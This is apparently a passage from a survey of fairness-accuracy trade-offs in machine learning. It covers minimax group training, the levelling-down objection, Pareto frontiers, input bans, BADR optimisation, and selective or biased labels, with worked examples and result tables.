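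The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five splits of the data. "Equal groups" means training sampled every group equally often. The last row shows the minimax model after its decisions were adjusted with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues to make accuracy equal across groups.

| Method | All patients | Average of groups | Worst group | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
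| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Equal groups | 79.4 | 77.5 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then post-processing | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Minimax training raised accuracy in the worst group from 19.0% to 72.6%. Sampling the groups equally was enough to produce most of that improvement. Overall accuracy fell by 13 percentage points, presumably because the model falsely flagged more survivors, who make up most of the data.

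Using the outcome to define the groups makes the result harder to interpret. Accuracy among patients who died is the share of deaths that the model predicted, so much of the improvement may come from correcting for how rare deaths are rather than from treating patients of different ages or ethnicities more alike.

The effect was much smaller on the Adult data with sex as the only attribute. For logistic regression, minimax training raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%. No method in the comparison exceeded 81.5% for men, so closing the remaining gap with these models would require many more errors for women.

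### The levelling-down objection

Martinez and colleagues prove that any model with equal errors in all groups has at least as high an error for every group as the minimax model. The equal error cannot be below the lowest achievable worst-group error, and no group's error under the minimax model is above that level. A policymaker who insists on equal errors can start from the minimax model and make its decisions worse for the groups with lower errors until all the errors match.

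Post-processing had this effect in the intensive care experiment. It reduced the largest difference from 17.1 to 11.4 points, but accuracy in the worst group did not improve, and average accuracy across the groups fell by 6 points. Martinez and colleagues call such losses "unnecessary harm" but leave the decision to policymakers.

Philosophers have also debated this problem, which Derek Parfit named the levelling-down objection in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be better in one respect, because it would remove the inequality between them and blind people. Critics of egalitarianism find this absurd, since nobody would benefit.

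Larry Temkin replies in *Inequality* (1993) that the objection assumes one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. They think, for instance, that it is bad when wicked people fare better than good people, even if changing this would benefit nobody. An egalitarian can also hold that levelling down is better in one respect but worse overall, because equality is not the only thing that matters.

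Parfit also described a view that avoids the objection, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This supports helping the worst-off group without giving any value to equality itself. The minimax rule is a more extreme version because it would raise group a's error from 0.10 to 0.19 to lower group b's from 0.200 to 0.199.

The objection is also weaker when members of the two groups compete. If an employer has a fixed number of jobs, wrongly rejecting someone in group a may give a job to someone in group b. Requiring equal errors could also lead a company to collect better data on group b, which would help that group. But neither argument applies when one group's diagnoses are made less accurate only to match the other's.

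### When an egalitarian would accept more errors for everyone

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, study a frontier that allows for both sides of this dispute. They say one model beats another if its error for group a, its error for group b and the gap between the two are all no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The frontier contains every achievable pair of group errors that no other achievable pair beats. It therefore keeps the models that some reasonable planner might choose, including planners who value equality for its own sake.

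Three such planners would judge the two models from the start of this section differently:

| Planner | Quantity to minimise | Errors of 0.10 and 0.20 | Errors of 0.20 and 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Average error (equal groups) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Rawlsian | The larger error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Egalitarian | Difference between the errors | 0.10 | 0 |

Many planners fall between these positions and minimise a weighted sum of the two errors and the gap. Moving to the second model adds 0.10 to group a's error and removes 0.10 from the gap, so these planners prefer the second model exactly when they put more weight on the gap than on group a's error. For the objective error + λ × unfairness, with groups of equal size, this means λ above 0.5.

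Some people do have such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and others (2007) on dividing payoffs, in which 31% of subjects chose more equal allocations that were dominated. People may feel differently about medical errors than about payoffs in an experiment.

The inputs determine whether a planner ever has reason to choose a model that is worse for both groups. The test compares the groups' errors under two models, the one with the lowest possible error for group a and the one with the lowest possible error for group b. The inputs are group-skewed if the same group has the lower error under both models, and group-balanced if each group has lower error than the other under its own best model.

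With balanced inputs, no planner in this framework should choose a dominated model. Some undominated model, or random mixture of models, between the two groups' best models has the same error in both groups. Suppose that error is 0.15. If a dominated model has an error of at least 0.15 in both groups, the equal-error model is no worse for either group and has no gap. If the dominated model's error is instead 0.12 in group a, the undominated model with the same error in group a has a lower error in group b. Its error in group b is still above 0.15, so its gap is also smaller.

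With skewed inputs, the undominated models never reverse which group does better. If none of them has the smallest possible gap, narrowing the gap beyond what they achieve requires more errors in both groups. Skew can arise when the inputs mean the same thing for both groups but are less accurate for one, as when a hospital keeps poorer records on low-income patients. Inputs tend to be balanced when they predict outcomes equally well in both groups but in different ways.

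Liang and colleagues checked two healthcare datasets. One covers 48,784 Black and white patients and was used to predict which of them would have the most chronic illnesses in the following year. The model that was best for Black patients had an error rate of 4.2% for them and 1.9% for white patients. The model that was best for white patients had an error rate of 4.9% for Black patients and 1.8% for white patients. White patients had the lower error rate under both models, so the inputs are skewed. Race is not an input to the algorithm, so it cannot simply make worse decisions about white patients alone.

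Part of this difference arises because serious illness is more common among the Black patients. Flagging nobody would be wrong about 6% of Black patients and 2% of white patients. Equal error rates may therefore be a poor goal here, especially if the hospital mainly wants to avoid missing people who need care.

The other dataset has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes, used to predict whether they would return to hospital. The error rate was about 39% for both women and men, whichever group the model was trained for, so there is no fairness reason to accept a less accurate model here.

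According to the published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), making a model less accurate for everyone to narrow the gap is "justified if and only if inputs are group skewed". "Justified" here means that some planner with the permitted preferences would choose it. A hospital can use the theorem to determine when the levelling-down dispute matters in practice, but not to decide which side is right.

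### Banning an input

Regulators often control what information an algorithm may use, while a company that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm. Liang and colleagues also analyse this situation, and let the regulator ban an input or add noise to it.

In one of their examples, an extra input such as a test score gives errors of 0 in one group and 0.40 in the other. Without it, both errors are 0.50. An egalitarian regulator that cannot treat the groups differently would ban the test score, even though the ban raises the error in both groups. If the regulator can use group membership, it can instead keep the score accurate for the worse-off group and add noise to it for the other, so that both errors are 0.40.

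Both policies level down, but the second does less damage. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that if group membership is available, completely banning another input makes every regulator in their framework worse off, provided the input would change the best decision for some people in each group. They apply this to university admissions in the United States, where the Supreme Court's ban on considering race may give some universities a reason to drop test scores. However, the model leaves out limits on the number of places and unequal access to tests.

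### Choosing among undominated models

Training with a fairness penalty can produce a model that is dominated on group losses, meaning that another model has a lower loss for one group and no higher loss for the other. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) shows this for logistic regression on three samples of the census employment data. As the penalty increased, the models moved well away from the Pareto front of losses for men and women.

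The BADR method uses the fairness measure only to choose the group weights. The inner problem is to train a model on the weighted sum of group losses, which keeps the model on the front. The outer problem is to choose the weights that make the trained model as fair as possible. With two groups, this means choosing only one number.

The outer problem needs to know how changing a group's weight would affect the fairness of the trained model. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss. Solving

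H v = −(gradient of the unfairness measure)

gives a vector v. The effect of increasing group g's weight is then the inner product of v with the gradient of group g's loss. Solving this exactly after every change would be slow, so the large-scale version takes one small step on the model, one on v and one on the weights in each round.

Tanji and colleagues tested the method on 102 datasets about employment and commuting, with sex as the sensitive attribute. It gave fairer models than minimax training at almost the same accuracy. The unfairness measure compares the scores of people from different groups who have similar outcomes.

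| Method | Test accuracy | Test unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.28% | 0.295 |
| Minimax | 76.33% | 0.337 |
| Equal weight for each group | 76.37% | 0.343 |
| Best model trained on one group | 75.85% | 0.318 |

The improvement is modest, and the results do not include a model trained with an ordinary fairness penalty. BADR would never choose the model with errors of 0.20 in both groups, so it cannot satisfy an egalitarian who would accept levelling down. Unfairness had several local minima as the weights changed, so the search can stop at a poor set of weights.

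Surrogates also remain a problem, because the front is defined in terms of losses and the outer problem needs a smooth surrogate for any gap in decisions between groups.

Tanji and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that minimax models are always undominated when the group losses are convex. Several models can tie for the smallest worst-group loss, and some of them may be dominated. For example, if a model has two parameters and the group losses are w₁² and 1 + w₂², every model with w₂ = 0 and w₁ between −1 and 1 is minimax, with a worst loss of 1, but only the one with w₁ = 0 is undominated. Strictly convex losses rule out such ties, and the regularised losses in the paper's experiments are strictly convex.

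### Outcomes known only for accepted people

Martinez and colleagues assume that the labels are trustworthy, as does anyone who estimates the best achievable front. But a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant commits an offence while awaiting trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what one can still learn about the front.

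The main case measures accuracy by the error rate in each group and fairness by the demographic parity gap. The gap depends only on decisions, so missing labels do not affect it. They do make the error rates uncertain, because each missing label could be positive or negative.

Comparing two rules can still give a definite answer. Suppose a bank's current rule refuses all 100 applicants with a certain profile. In the past, loan officers lent to 70 such people, of whom 60 repaid and 10 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 30 would have repaid.

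| Assumption about the other 30 | Mistakes if the bank refuses all | Mistakes if the bank approves all |
|---|---|---|
| All would default | 60 | 40 |
| All would repay | 90 | 10 |

Approving these applicants avoids between 20 and 80 errors, so it is better whatever the missing labels are. An alternative always compares least favourably with the current rule when every missing label agrees with the current rule's decision. If the alternative makes fewer errors even then, it makes fewer errors under every other assumption about the missing labels.

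Liu and colleagues extend this reasoning to the frontier. If the current rule is not on the frontier under the least favourable assumption, they can construct a single alternative that reduces both groups' errors without widening the demographic parity gap, whatever the missing labels are. They also calculate the largest improvement any rule can guarantee for both groups. If the current rule is on the frontier under that assumption, the data cannot rule out that it is already efficient.

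They can also describe the set of all points that lie on the frontier under some assignment of the missing labels. Different points may require different assumptions about the same people's labels, so this set is not a frontier. A regulator therefore could not treat the set's edge as a list of trade-offs that are all available together.

Researchers can draw much stronger conclusions if the missing labels are missing at random, meaning that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of repaying whether or not they received a loan. They can then give more weight to the people whose outcomes are known. If a quarter of applicants with a certain profile received loans, each borrower counts four times. The frontier then has a single value that researchers can estimate. But the assumption fails if loan officers learned something useful in interviews and did not record it.

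Both approaches need some known outcomes for every kind of applicant, so neither can evaluate lending to people whom every bank has always refused. The bounds also require examples of both repayment and default. Liu and colleagues are still developing software and applications to real data, so it is not yet clear how often the bounds will be narrow enough to be useful.

They also find that balanced inputs no longer rule out levelling down when fairness means equal approval rates. If the set of achievable outcomes has no sharp corners, a planner can have reason to accept lower accuracy for both groups unless every model that is undominated on group errors already has equal approval rates, which will rarely be true.

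### Is the trade-off an effect of biased labels?

Labels can also be wrong, as when annotators mistake a dialect for abuse. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 who are qualified, but past reviewers recorded 20 of the qualified applicants in group b as unqualified. One model reproduces these records, and another approves everyone who is truly qualified.

| Model | Demographic parity gap | Error against the records | Error against the truth |
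|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Approves the qualified | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two models show a trade-off between accuracy and fairness when evaluated against the recorded labels, but the second model is both more accurate and fairer when evaluated against the true labels.

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this idea by varying the amount and type of bias in data under controlled conditions. When they evaluated the models against unbiased labels, the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and in some cases fairer models were more accurate. They also used a fairness requirement to train on unlabelled data, which improved both fairness and accuracy.

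The result depends on the true share of qualified applicants in each group. In the example above, the shares are equal, so a perfect model has no demographic parity gap. If group b had only 30 qualified applicants and the records were correct, requiring equal approval rates would add mistakes.

Blum and Stangl (2020) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that training on biased labels with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the true data under several models of bias. Sharma and Deshpande (2024) extended this result to more general data and classifiers in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* Their general result requires that the most accurate classifier on the true data already satisfies the fairness constraint. Justifying that assumption takes evidence from outside the biased data.

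In *Empirical Observation of Negligible Fairness–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) questioned the trade-off using ordinary labels. They studied programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that could not serve everyone in need. Adjusting who was selected, so that the programmes reached a similar share of the people in need in each group, greatly reduced disparities with negligible loss of accuracy.

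Limited places help to explain this. Suppose a programme replaces ten people from group a who each have a 30% chance of needing help with ten from group b who each have a 28% chance. On average, it reaches only 0.2 fewer people in need. The loss is small because the people swapped are near the cut-off.

Other evidence suggests that small trade-offs are common but not universal. In the census experiments by Ding and colleagues, the loss of accuracy from demographic parity varied widely between states. Liang and colleagues found a potentially strong conflict between accuracy and fairness in one healthcare dataset and almost none in another.

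All of these comparisons use recorded labels, so they cannot show whether a trade-off would remain if the labels were correct. To find out, a bank could lend to a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and an employer could have independent reviewers reassess a random sample of past applications.
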